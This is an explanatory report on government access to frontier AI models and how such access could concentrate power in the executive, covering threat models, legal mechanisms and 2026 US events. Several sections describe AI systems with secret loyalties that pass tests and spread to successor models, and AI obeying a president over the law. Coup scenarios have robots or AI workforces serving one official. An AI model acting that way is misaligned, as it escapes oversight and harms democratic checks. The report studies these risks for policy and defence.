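# Mandated state access to frontier AI and the risk of concentrating power in the executive branch

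## What state access means and why some people object to it

A frontier model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. A few companies build such models, and their executives and senior staff, the lab insiders, can use them before anyone else or with fewer restrictions. State access is any right or practice that lets a government test, use, ration or alter a frontier model before the public can use it, or on better terms. Some people want governments to have guaranteed access so that lab insiders are not the only ones with the strongest models. Others object that the access would go to the executive branch, meaning the head of government and the ministries, armed forces and agencies that answer to that person. They argue that a leader could use the access to escape the checks on their power.

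### Why companies use their strongest models before release

After a company finishes training a model, its staff test it and add safeguards before releasing it to the public. During this time they also use the model for their own work, including to help build the next one. According to *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, internal use begins months before public release. Employees can also use "helpful-only" versions, which have few of the safeguards that make the public version refuse dangerous requests.

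Forethought expects this head start to matter more as models improve. Companies will probably withhold the most dangerous abilities, such as advanced hacking and weapons research, for a long time or for good. If AI speeds up AI research, a lead of a few months will also mean a much larger gap in ability. Many researchers inside these companies need powerful models for their work today, but a company that automates that work could limit full access to its senior leaders, and a chief executive could demand unmonitored use on grounds of productivity. Outsiders might not notice, since no rule required companies to tell the public what their internal models could do when Forethought published its report in April 2025.

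People who fear a power grab by lab insiders worry about a few unelected people having abilities that nobody else has, and that perhaps nobody else knows about. In 2025, companies did use their models internally before release and give staff less restricted versions. The shrinking number of people with access is a forecast, which Forethought illustrates with invented scenarios.

### The case for access and the objection to it

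Voters cannot remove a company's executives, and a government that first sees a dangerous model on release day has no time to prepare. With early access, officials can check a company's claims, look for signs that insiders are misusing a model, and repair weak points in public systems before attackers have similar tools. A government that waits may also lose its chance to act. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that once somebody has trained a catastrophically dangerous model, other states may have no way to verify that every copy is gone. Barnett proposes chip monitoring and limits on training rather than access to models, but the reason for acting early also applies to access. Even Forethought, which counts heads of state among the most likely coup leaders, wants governments to oversee frontier developers more closely and wants developers to share strategic capabilities with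 the executive and the legislature. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a 2026 commentary from a British defence think tank, treats government access as neither new nor necessarily illegitimate.

The objection can accept nearly all of this, because it concerns who receives the access. It runs as follows:

1. State access goes to the executive branch, which runs the agencies that have the staff, the security clearances and the legal powers to receive it.
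2. The executive already commands the armed forces and the police and administers the law. Lab insiders do not.
3. Advanced AI reduces the executive's need for human cooperation, because it can do work that soldiers, analysts and civil servants do now and can refuse to do.
4. State access may therefore move the danger of a power grab from the companies to the government, or enlarge it by joining the models to force and legal authority.

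The first premise describes current practice well, but a legislature could write a rule that gives access to itself or to a court-appointed expert instead. The second is plainly true of national governments. It fits the European Commission poorly, because the Commission enforces EU law but has no army or police force.

The argument depends most on the third premise, which is also the least certain. Forethought argues that even dictators need soldiers and clerks, whose power to refuse spreads control through society, and that AI able to replace them would remove this restraint. Forethought wrote in 2025 that this would require much more capable systems than existed then, and that some of the danger would arise only after governments and armed forces had deployed them. A weaker version of the premise is that cheap AI labour would let a leader use the many legal powers that governments rarely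 exercise, because they lack the staff, against chosen opponents.

State access may or may not concentrate power, because the company keeps its model and the government becomes a second holder. If the two distrust each other, each can expose what the other does. But a president and a chief executive who cooperate are more dangerous than either alone.

### Exclusive access, loyalty, coups and backsliding

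Exclusive access means that one person or small group has AI capabilities that nobody able to check their power has. The threat depends on how far ahead they are. For example, a president's staff with an excellent hacking model are more of a threat if the people who defend the legislature's and the army's networks are a generation behind than if they have the same model.

Singular loyalty is an AI system's openly built-in obedience to one leader or small group. It can look harmless. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a head of state, as commander-in-chief, presses for military robots that obey presidential orders. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the president, without settling which takes priority when the two conflict. A secret loyalty, by contrast, is a hidden disposition in an AI system to advance one actor's interests. Such a system would pass its tests and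 work normally for its owners until it had a chance to act. Forethought thinks company executives are the most likely to plant a secret loyalty, though officials could too, and warns that a secretly loyal model that helps build its successors could pass the loyalty on to them. Researchers have already built demonstration models that hide a goal they were trained to have, but in 2025 Forethought judged that kind of deception basic and easy to discover.

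An AI-enabled coup is an illegitimate seizure of power by a small group that uses AI to do what once required many human supporters. In Forethought's example, a president and a few officials keep the best hacking tools to themselves while the army replaces soldiers with robots. When the legislature resists, the president hacks the robots' control systems, disables some robots, uses the rest to impose martial law, and disbands the legislature. Forethought counts over 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. They have been rare in mature democracies because soldiers there stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect their comrades to do the same, a safeguard that an army of robots might not provide.

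In democratic backsliding, people who already hold office gradually remove democratic checks on their power. In another hypothetical case, a head of state with exclusive access to a superhuman AI workforce uses it to win large majorities with targeted messages, surveil the population and bring selective lawsuits against opponents, until few checks remain. Many of these steps could be legal, so a state-access rule that forbids only unlawful use would protect better against a coup than against backsliding.

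### Four kinds of access

A government tests a model by running it to learn what it can do and how it fails. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes testing agreements under which NIST, the US standards agency, would receive major new models from the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI before and after their release.

Using a model means applying it to the government's own work. On 5 June 2026, President Donald Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum that directs the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals". The purpose is for staff to use the models in their jobs, regardless of any test results.

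A government can also practise gatekeeping by deciding who else gets a model and when. Under *Executive Order 14409* (2026), in the Federal Register, developers and the US government can jointly choose "trusted partners", organisations that may use a new model before its general release.

Altering a model means changing how it behaves, for one session or permanently. The nearest example in current law is the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), under which the Commission may ask for access to "inspect and modify the system state" while it interacts with a model. An evaluator might do this to find out whether a model is concealing an ability. The clause concerns evaluation and does not authorise the Commission to retrain the model that customers use. But the same article permits access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns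 inputs into outputs. Anyone who holds a copy of the weights has the technical means to retrain that copy.

A rule that grants one of these kinds of access may lead to the others, partly for practical reasons. An official who wants to know whether a model can break into a well-defended network has to let it try on one, and so has a user's access during the test. A worrying result is then a reason to restrict the model, and the same body often both tests models and restricts them. The European Commission can evaluate a model and, in urgent cases, can keep one off the market on a preliminary finding of an infringement. The search for secret loyalties is a reason for even deeper access. Forethought wants auditors to see a model's internals and training data, and ideally the training code. An agency with all of that and a copy of the weights would have much of what it needs to plant a loyalty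 of its own.

Institutions and precedent also tend to expand state access. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, calls the June order "voluntary in form" but points out that it sets up lasting arrangements, including classified benchmarks and a review window. Another firm's note, Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), describes the voluntary framework as a possible foundation for more substantial federal oversight. RUSI says more bluntly that a government "can also" command what companies offer voluntarily. These are predictions, and careful drafting can limit the expansion. The EU regulation, for instance, requires access to be appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation, a limit that is missing when a rule grants "access" without specifying the kind.

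### What is compulsory and what is voluntary

The United States once had a compulsory federal duty, but it was a duty to report. In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023), printed in the Federal Register. Section 4.2(a) relied on the Defense Production Act, a statute that gives the president powers over private industry for national defence. It told the Commerce Secretary to require companies that were developing the most powerful models, or intended to, to report on:

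- their training plans and the security around training
- who owned and held the model weights, and how the company protected them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws

Until the secretary set other criteria, the duty covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. The section gave officials information, reports and records, but no right to run a model. The duty rested on a presidential order, and it ended after less than fifteen months when Trump revoked the whole order on 20 January 2025.

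In July 2026 the Congressional Research Service described federal pre-release access as voluntary, and the June order states that it creates no mandatory licensing or preclearance requirement. NSPM-11 directs agencies, not companies.

The European Union has gone further. Article 92 of its AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92* page. Under the official consolidated text, the European Commission's *Article 92*, the Commission's AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose model to check whether the provider is obeying the Act, if the documents the Office has already obtained are not enough, or to investigate systemic risks at EU level. The Commission may request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. The provider must comply with the request, which must state its legal basis, purpose, reasons,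 deadline and the fines for refusal.

Under the implementing regulation of July 2026, a request may cover weights, system state, the hosting infrastructure, and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission may also require the provider to switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do, to the extent necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. This is sensible because a company that can watch a test can prepare for the next one, but an outside overseer might later need that record. The wording of Article 92 doesn't settle whether the power covers a model that a company uses only internally, which is the case that most worries people who fear lab insiders.

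California, New York and Illinois have passed laws for large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. The texts are in AGORA's archive copy of *California SB 53* (2025); the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as a 2026 bill amends it; and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the engrossed version from before it was signed. The dates the laws take effect come from three law-firm notes: Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

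| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | Same | Same |
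| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |

The reporting duties in all three require companies to hand over documents, but none lets a state official run a model. Illinois comes closest to inspection, but it sends an independent auditor. The auditor may see all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, and the state receives a redacted report.

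The summaries of internal use come closer than anything else in US law to showing what lab insiders have, but they are designed for a different danger. All three laws define catastrophic risk as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. That definition might not cover insiders who directed a model at every step of a takeover. It also might not cover a federal government that removed checks on itself by legal means, because each law excludes "lawful activity of the federal government".

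## Tracing how access could become executive power

Officials could turn access to a frontier model into power over legislators, courts or opponents in five ways, though access alone does not give them that power. They might use the model for tasks that nobody else can do as well, or have it do work that civil servants and soldiers could refuse to do. They might also decide who else gets the model, influence how its developer trains it, or take over its development. These paths can overlap, but they need different conditions, and a drafter can block each at a different point.

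### Path 1: Use

This path begins with a legitimate grant of access, for example to find weak points in government networks. The president's staff then use the same model to search the statutes for powers that no recent president has exercised, plan negotiations with legislators, write personalised messages to voters, or go through an opponent's finances. If the legislature, the courts and the other parties have weaker models, they will notice the results late and respond slowly.

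Forethought expects heads of state to be well placed to demand such access, because they can cite national security and the developer's employees would find it hard to stop them. Forethought, whose analysis concerns AI that outperforms the best human experts, estimates that by 2030 a company could afford to run millions or billions of copies, each doing a month's or even a year's thinking in a day. A leader who alone had such a workforce could ask it how to weaken checks on their power without appearing to, and how to get AI systems that obey them into the army. In Forethought's backsliding scenario, the head of state eventually launches a cyberattack on his own country's infrastructure, blames a foreign power, invokes emergency powers and dissolves the legislature. By then he has won landslide elections, so a rule that applies only after an obvious crime may come too late.

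Legal scholars describe a nearer-term and less dramatic version of this risk. In *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (2025), Rozenshtein, a law professor who once worked in the Justice Department's national security division, sets out five mechanisms by which AI could concentrate power in the US presidency. Four of them expand what a president can do, and one of those four is law enforcement. The United States has thousands of criminal statutes and millions of regulations, far more than officials can enforce, so they choose which cases to pursue. The Supreme Court has held that judges should presumptively not review a decision not to pursue a violation, because agencies must ration limited resources.

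AI that could detect every violation would end that scarcity of enforcement. Rozenshtein imagines a single system that finds every person who has overstayed a visa and generates an enforcement action against each. A president could argue that the constitutional duty to execute the laws faithfully permits or even requires this. Enforcement would then be harsher than Congress intended, because legislators set high penalties assuming that prosecutors would ignore minor cases. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) likewise warns that AI enforcement could give unprecedented legal power to the people who control the AI agents.

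Enforcing every law against everyone would anger a president's own supporters, which offers some protection against it. The greater danger is that a system detects everyone's violations and a president pursues only those of opponents. Rozenshtein suggests that perfectly consistent enforcement might satisfy the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, but a president who picks targets could not use that defence. The targets would still have to prove that they were singled out, and for that they would need records of people the system flagged but officials did not pursue.

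His other three mechanisms in this group concern emergencies, public messages and secrecy:

- AI-assisted attacks could keep the threat level permanently high. The United States already has more than 40 continuing national emergencies, and courts usually defer to presidents who invoke them.
- The First Amendment does not restrict the government's own speech, and AI makes it nearly free to send every citizen a different message about the same scandal.
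- In national security, a model that even its designers cannot fully explain may sit inside a classified programme, a combination that the law professor Ashley Deeks calls the "double black box". An automated cyber operation could finish before Congress knew that it had begun.

Turning access into executive power depends on having exclusive access to a model, or at least enough computing power to run many more copies than others who have it. Bypassing the agency that first received the model also helps, since that agency's lawyers and security staff may see what users ask of it. The best point to intervene is therefore when a model that one agency obtained for one purpose is moved to another office or used for another task. An early sign would be unlogged accounts for the president's political staff.

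### Path 2: Replacement

Presidents rely on other people to carry out their orders, and those people have reasons to hesitate. *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) lists several: US law protects employees who refuse illegal orders, a later administration could prosecute those who obey them, and staff have their own moral and political commitments. Some also talk to outsiders. The My Lai massacre and the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib became public because people inside the government spoke up. An AI system has none of these incentives by default, and its makers will build it to keep government secrets.

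Even human officials rarely refuse orders. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) recalls the sociologist Max Weber's ideal civil servant, who carries out an order "exactly as if the order agreed with their own convictions". The paper nonetheless argues that bureaucracy depends on officials who are moral agents, able to bear responsibility for what they do. Replacing officials with AI would matter mainly in the few cases where an order was plainly illegal or abhorrent, since in many others a civil servant would have obeyed anyway.

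Access would probably become executive power in stages. An agency adopts AI to save time, and its staff approve what the system drafts. Managers then leave posts empty when people retire, or penalise staff who slow work down by disagreeing. Eventually the system carries out a leader's instructions without any staff in between. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a popular president moves faster, announcing AI systems throughout the executive branch that put presidential directives first and make only minimal legal checks. Officials resign in protest, but he no longer needs to fill their posts, and judges under pressure let the deployment continue.

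#### A model of the president's preferences

Rozenshtein's fifth mechanism would give a president much of this control while the staff stayed in their jobs. Many US lawyers and judges hold the "unitary executive" theory, under which all executive authority belongs to the president, who must therefore be able to direct everyone who exercises it. In practice, one person cannot supervise nearly three million employees. Harry Truman predicted in 1952 that Dwight Eisenhower, a former general, would give orders from the Oval Office and nothing would happen.

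A president has attention for perhaps 20 or 30 major issues. Rozenshtein suggests that AI could remove this limit through an imagined system called "TrumpGPT". Its developers would train a model on the president's speeches, orders and social media posts. Agencies would run memos, agendas and recommendations through it to check them against the president's likely wishes. White House staff would occasionally show the president a sample of the model's decisions and correct it based on the president's reaction. The model could then supply a presidential "opinion" on minor matters such as a wetlands permit or the labelling of organic food.

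He points to an early attempt in 2025 by the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team. According to his lecture, DOGE used Llama 2, an openly available model from Meta, to sort federal employees' replies to a resignation offer, and later used AI to judge from their weekly summaries whether their work was essential. He was more cautious in a later conversation, saying he relied on press reports and did not know how far the team had got. If the account is right, a state-access rule would also have limited effect on this path, because anyone can download an open model. Meta could not have refused, and DOGE needed no special right of access.

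That conversation was with the legal scholar Jack Goldsmith, who doubts in *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that a model could reliably learn what a president wants. His example is a US attack on a suspected drug-smuggling boat, in which the commander ordered a second strike that Trump later said he would not have wanted. He adds that discussion between agencies brings up facts the president did not know, and that a sensible president might prefer a model trained on an expert cabinet secretary. He is also very sceptical that the US government has the competence to build such a system within three to five years.

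Rozenshtein replies that the model needs only to follow the president's wishes better than human subordinates do. He expects it to help least with prominent decisions, such as a military strike, and most with obscure ones that no political appointee is watching. He concedes that total control is unlikely soon, but thinks that a presidency even 10 percent more powerful would matter a great deal. He thinks some of this would be easy, since officials could already build a model that scores every asylum application and adjust it until it rejects them all. This example is the most persuasive part of his case because it requires only one official with authority over the threshold for rejection, not a model that understands what the president wants.

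Goldsmith also asks why this is bad, given that voters elect the president and not the bureaucracy. If the systems obey the law, central control might make government more democratic. Rozenshtein answers that nobody yet knows how to make an AI system reliably follow the law, and that a balance between president, Congress and civil service may express what voters want better than one person can. He also suggests imagining the same power in the hands of the other party. Even a supporter of strong presidential control could object to a system that carries out illegal orders, so a drafter need not settle the dispute.

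#### The reply that information is the greater danger

DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer writing in the legal publication Lawfare, expects the larger gain in power to come from information flowing up to the president, and argues that Rozenshtein has the direction wrong. *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model* describes a "Presidential Model" with a single interface in the Oval Office, behind which separate AI agents would draw on classified and unclassified data. There might be one agent for each department, or one each for briefings, legal analysis and criticism of plans. DiNapoli thinks such a tool is inevitable because chief executives already use AI this way and a president will not want to know less than his subordinates.

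Few laws would limit a president's use of a frontier AI model. Most restrictions on the US government's use of AI come from executive orders and agency directives, which do not legally bind the president. The Fourth Amendment would still restrict surveillance of Americans, and the Presidential Records Act might require staff to keep some of the model's inputs and outputs. Congress could also refuse to fund the model unless its logs were preserved, but a president could claim executive privilege over the conversations. DiNapoli also warns that a model's tendency to flatter its user could create an echo chamber at the top of government.

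DiNapoli's version is easier to build because one office can adopt it without changing how any agency works. But a president who knows more still has to send orders through people. DiNapoli's model therefore belongs largely to the path of use, and becomes a means of replacement only when something like Rozenshtein's model carries the president's orders down through the agencies. A law that regulated only the systems inside agencies would not cover a tool used in the Oval Office.

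Procurement and budget decisions offer the best chance to stop AI from replacing staff, because rebuilding a department after its experienced people have left could take years. The number of AI systems in government is a poor warning sign. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Trump promised to drain the swamp* (2026) cites an official inventory of 3,611 uses of AI across the executive branch as of 13 April 2026, but O'Keefe and his co-authors judged in May that AI had not yet fundamentally changed how that branch works. A better sign is a rule that employees must justify any departure from the system's answer. In an army, a better sign would be an AI specification that puts the commander-in-chief's orders above the law or leaves unclear which takes priority.

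### Path 3: Gatekeeping

A government that helps decide who gets a model early can favor its friends and make its rivals wait. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning US think tank, gives an example in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Before an election, the administration could name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner but not the Democratic National Committee. The Republicans would then campaign with the newest models while the Democrats used older ones, and the public might never find out. The think tank also gives a commercial example, in which the president holds back one company's model but lets a competitor his family has invested in go ahead.

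Both cases are hypothetical, and the first would help the party in power only under several conditions. The new model must be much better at something useful in a campaign, the wait must cover the weeks when that advantage matters, and the rival committee must be unable to get a similar model from another company. The developer must also cooperate, because under the June order, the government and developer choose trusted partners jointly. A company could refuse to add a party committee, but it might hesitate to do so if it needed the same officials to approve its next release.

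Secrecy makes favouritism easier. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September 2026 that the White House had not published the voluntary framework it finalised in August. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* suggested that membership of the trusted-partner programme might be among the most sought-after in corporate America. When many companies want a place but cannot read the criteria, officials gain influence over them, even if they never misuse it. A bank or broadcaster that hopes to join has a reason not to criticise those officials.

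Giving a party committee access would be blatant and likely to cause a scandal if it leaked. Officials could more safely favour a friendly contractor, law firm or media company, which could plausibly claim to need the model. They could also leave out the legislature's auditors, which would attract less notice than adding a party committee and could weaken oversight more.

This path has to be stopped when partners are chosen for early access, because a court cannot rerun a campaign in which one side had better tools. Published criteria would help, particularly if they tied early access to a specific need such as securing a power grid. The warning signs are that partners have no such need, or that similar applicants wait very different lengths of time without explanation.

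### Path 4: Shaping

Officials can also influence what a model does for everyone. The Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, explains how in *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*. Frontier companies depend on the US executive branch in several ways:

- Agencies buy their products. In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with four frontier AI companies, each worth up to $200 million.
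- The Commerce Department grants or withholds export licences for the chips on which the companies depend.
- The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission enforce antitrust law.
- Security authorisations determine which products an agency may buy at all.

Now suppose that the same branch tests the models. Its evaluators tell a company which answers concern them, and the company changes the model before the next test. They don't have to threaten the company, because companies in heavily regulated industries learn to anticipate what their regulator wants. The foundation calls evaluation "dual-use" because the access that lets officials check a model for hidden loyalties also lets them shape its behaviour. Congressional offices may then use the altered model, since they largely use the same commercial products as the public. A slight bias in which policy option the model lists first,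 or which evidence it leaves out of a summary, could influence thousands of memos.

Officials can pressure a company to change a model for ordinary safety reasons. In 2026 the US government lifted export controls on two Anthropic models after the company added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* acknowledges that the new filter blocks harmless requests more often, and reports that CAISI, the Commerce Department centre that tests frontier models, examined the safeguards. Nothing in this episode shows political shaping, but it does show that a company under pressure can change a model quickly and that users may notice only a few more refusals.

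Governments have also openly sought political changes to AI models. *Position* (2026), a paper on how alignment methods could serve censors, describes China's 2023 rules for generative AI, which require output to match "socialist core values". It also reports that the Trump administration pressured US companies to remove instructions about diversity, equity and inclusion, and warns that companies can impose their own ideology in the same way. *Prompt Governance?* (2026) examines the July 2025 order against "woke AI" in federal agencies and the December 2025 memorandum that followed it, which together set conditions for companies that sell language models to the government. The memorandum lets sellers choose whether to disclose the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a user's question. Buyers can reasonably set terms for their own copies, but a company may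 find it cheaper to give everyone the version that satisfies its largest regulator.

Informal pressure is hard to challenge in court. During the pandemic, Biden White House officials urged social media platforms to remove posts the officials considered misinformation, and publicly raised the possibility of antitrust action and changes to the platforms' legal protections. Two courts concluded this was probably unconstitutional coercion. The Supreme Court reversed because the plaintiffs lacked standing, and did not decide whether the pressure was lawful. A user of a subtly altered model would have even less evidence to bring to court.

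A company's incentive to please officials might lead it to soften criticism of a president or avoid a sensitive subject, since many small, deniable choices can produce that result. This incentive is less likely to produce a model with a secret loyalty, because people would have to deliberately train the model to serve someone and then hide the work. Few companies would do that merely because they guessed an official might like it. Competition also limits obvious bias because users can compare companies' answers, though this doesn't work if every company fears the same officials.

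Shaping is easiest when the people who test models share a superior with the people who can punish the company, and when nobody else sees what the testers ask for. A drafter could separate the two groups and require a written record of every requested change. The clearest sign of trouble would be a request for different political content in a test report. Closer contact between testers and political staff would be a weaker sign. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, reported that staff at the centre, since renamed CAISSI, had received requests to report informally to a White House office. The requests bring the testers closer to people who might want to change a model, but they are not evidence that anyone tried to.

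### Path 5: Absorption

Access may also grow until the government runs frontier AI development itself. Officials who test a model might decide it is too dangerous to leave on a company's servers and move the work into secure facilities. They would require clearances for the staff and provide the computing power. The other companies could then lose their chips or their permission to train models, or merge into the secure project. Each step has a plausible security reason, and by the time Forethought published its report, even a congressional commission had called for a single US programme modelled on the Manhattan Project.

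Forethought gives three reasons why one centralised project would make a coup more likely:

1. No outside group would understand the technology well enough to check the project's models for secret loyalties.
2. A project without competitors would have no commercial reason to share its best capabilities, so exclusive access would become more likely.
3. The government and the armed forces would depend on one supplier, so a single flaw or hidden loyalty could affect every system at once.

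A single project could, however, reduce the pressure to race, spend more on safety and protect its models better from foreign spies. Forethought accepts these advantages but advises against centralisation unless it is necessary to reduce other risks.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) makes a related argument in response to people who want the United States to build superintelligence before China does. They assume that the winner would gain a decisive military advantage over other states. The paper points out that such an advantage would also change the balance of power at home, so a democratic country could win the race and stop being a democracy as a result. This argument depends on the size of the advantage, because a project that was only slightly ahead would threaten neither foreign rivals nor domestic institutions in this way.

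An official below the president could also be the one who gains power. In another of Forethought's scenarios, the director of a government project replaces its researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. Those systems build a secret loyalty to him into software that the armed forces later use. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, combat robots surround the White House on the director's orders. A state takeover meant to remove the danger from lab insiders could therefore put a government insider in control of military forces.

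Absorption should be the easiest path to see coming because it needs a lot of money and probably new law. A legislature can stop it most easily while several companies still have the staff and computing power to continue on their own. After that, shutting down the project would mean giving up frontier development altogether, which few governments would choose in a crisis. Signs that absorption has begun include officials setting a company's research priorities and a request that the company give a model only to the executive.

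### Which paths need stronger AI or an illegal act

Forethought judged that the danger required far more capable AI. Six months later, Rozenshtein said that existing tools, or those of the next few years, would be enough for his five mechanisms. O'Keefe and his co-authors also say that existing systems could bring about many of these trends. The two positions are compatible because Forethought writes mainly about coups, while the lawyers describe something closer to democratic backsliding.

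| Path | Possible with present models | Needs stronger AI or wider deployment | Whether it needs an illegal act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Mass surveillance, automated enforcement, personalised messages, some cyberattacks | Strategy far beyond what human experts can offer | No for legal research or government speech; yes for hacking opponents |
| Replacement | Scoring applications, screening emails and memos | A state or army that runs with few people | Not while systems do lawful work; yes when they carry out a coup |
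| Gatekeeping | All of it | Nothing, though a larger gap between models raises the stakes | Perhaps not, though a court might find partisan selection unconstitutional |
| Shaping | Political bias, selective refusals | Secret loyalties that escape thorough audits and pass to later models | No if a company anticipates officials' wishes; coercion may be unlawful |
| Absorption | The takeover itself | An advantage large enough to overpower other institutions | No if the legislature authorises it |

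Forethought's 2025 judgement is most out of date on cyber capability. The Center for American Progress describes Anthropic's Mythos model, announced in April 2026, as having breakthrough cybersecurity abilities. But the coup that Forethought describes also requires an army of hackable robots. Existing tools already allow fewer people to do some military work. Rozenshtein reports that 20 people using Project Maven, a Pentagon system that analyses video, can match the work of 2,000. Those 20 can still refuse, but a leader who wants loyal staff needs to find far fewer people.

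The legality of these mechanisms is less settled than it may appear from the table. Rozenshtein believes they fit comfortably within current constitutional doctrine, but some depend on arguments that a president might make but no court has yet accepted. For instance, requiring every agency to follow a preference model could conflict with statutes that assign a decision to a particular official. Gatekeeping and anticipatory shaping cause the most difficulty because they require neither stronger AI nor a clear violation of the law.

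### People who can still refuse or leak

Many people could obstruct a president who tried to misuse a frontier model. Company engineers keep it running, security staff can read its logs, and agency lawyers review what officials do with its output. Any of them could call a journalist or refuse to help. Taking over a legislature would require far more people, including soldiers who expect their comrades to stay loyal to the constitution. This dependence on other people is the best reason to think an AI-enabled coup is not close in a mature democracy.

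The protection is weaker than the number of people involved might suggest. Forethought notes that past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. The quieter paths don't need many participants either. A handful of officials and executives could agree on a list of trusted partners, and a company that anticipates a regulator's wishes may act on them without being asked. People also tend to refuse only when they recognise that something is wrong, and an engineer who sees a request for a legal analysis of emergency powers has little reason to object.

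O'Keefe and colleagues add that officials may give their most controversial tasks to AI because it will not leak. If employees no longer handled the sensitive work, a department could keep most of them and still lose the check they provide. AI could also act faster than a court can issue an order, and might conceal the government's responsibility for acts such as hacking a rival politician.

A government could also come to depend less on the wider public. Strikes put pressure on a government because it needs the strikers' work, and Forethought argues that AI workers could make strikes ineffective. It also compares AI revenue to oil revenue. Governments funded by natural resources often become less accountable than those that tax their citizens, and a state that drew most of its income from a few AI companies might follow the same pattern. Both effects require an economy that AI has largely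 automated. Particular decisions could lose their human witnesses much sooner, so drafters have reason to specify which tasks humans must perform, such as certifying an election or ordering troops into a city.

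## What happened in the United States in 2026

At the start of 2026, US officials tested some frontier models by agreement with their developers. By the end of June, officials had also caused one company to withdraw two models from all its customers and persuaded another to limit a launch to a small group known to the government. Congress passed no new law authorising any of this.

### April and May: Mythos and the first plans for vetting

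In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company withheld it from the public. A small group of organisations could use it through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defending computer systems. Anthropic initially chose the members itself, and OpenAI did the same for Daybreak, its own cybersecurity programme.

Trump had spent his first year in office removing federal AI safety measures. By spring his staff were planning to vet new models before release, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*. Some officials wanted the government to see models first but have no power to block them, while others considered a formal review. The Commerce Department announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. People at the leading companies told Axios they were cooperating, partly to avoid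 harsher measures and partly to get defensive tools to the people who needed them.

ITPro's *Trump wants AI models 90 days before they go public* described an early draft of the president's order, under which developers would give officials access to models three months before release and keep them informed about models in development. The final order reduced the period to 30 days.

### 2 June: Executive Order 14409

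On 2 June, Trump signed an order that the White House published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Under Section 3, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects electronic intelligence, decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking ability. Officials had 60 days to design a voluntary framework for those models. A developer that takes part can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before its planned release to "other trusted partners", and can work with the government to select those partners.

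The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to partners, who receive it before the public does, and not from its public release, as news reports often say. The order does not limit how long the partners' stage may last, so officials could have a model for well over a month before ordinary users do.

The order's stated purpose for the partners' early access is to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. Officials would find it hard to justify treating a political party's national committee as critical infrastructure, but "secure innovation" is vague enough to cover almost any technology company they wanted to favour.

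The administration bases its claim that the system is voluntary on another clause in Section 3. The clause says that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. It protects companies less than it seems to, because it governs only how to read that section. Elsewhere, the order preserves all of agencies' existing legal powers and creates no right that anyone can enforce in court, so a company that felt coerced would have to sue under some other law. Ten days later, the Commerce Department restricted two models without relying on the order.

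### 12 June: the export-control letter

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* reported that Anthropic had opened Mythos to more than 150 organisations that month.

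Three days later, at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. News Times (2026), reprinting a Bloomberg story, reported that Lutnick required a government licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model. The rule applied even to foreign nationals who worked at Anthropic. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company disobeyed. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours.

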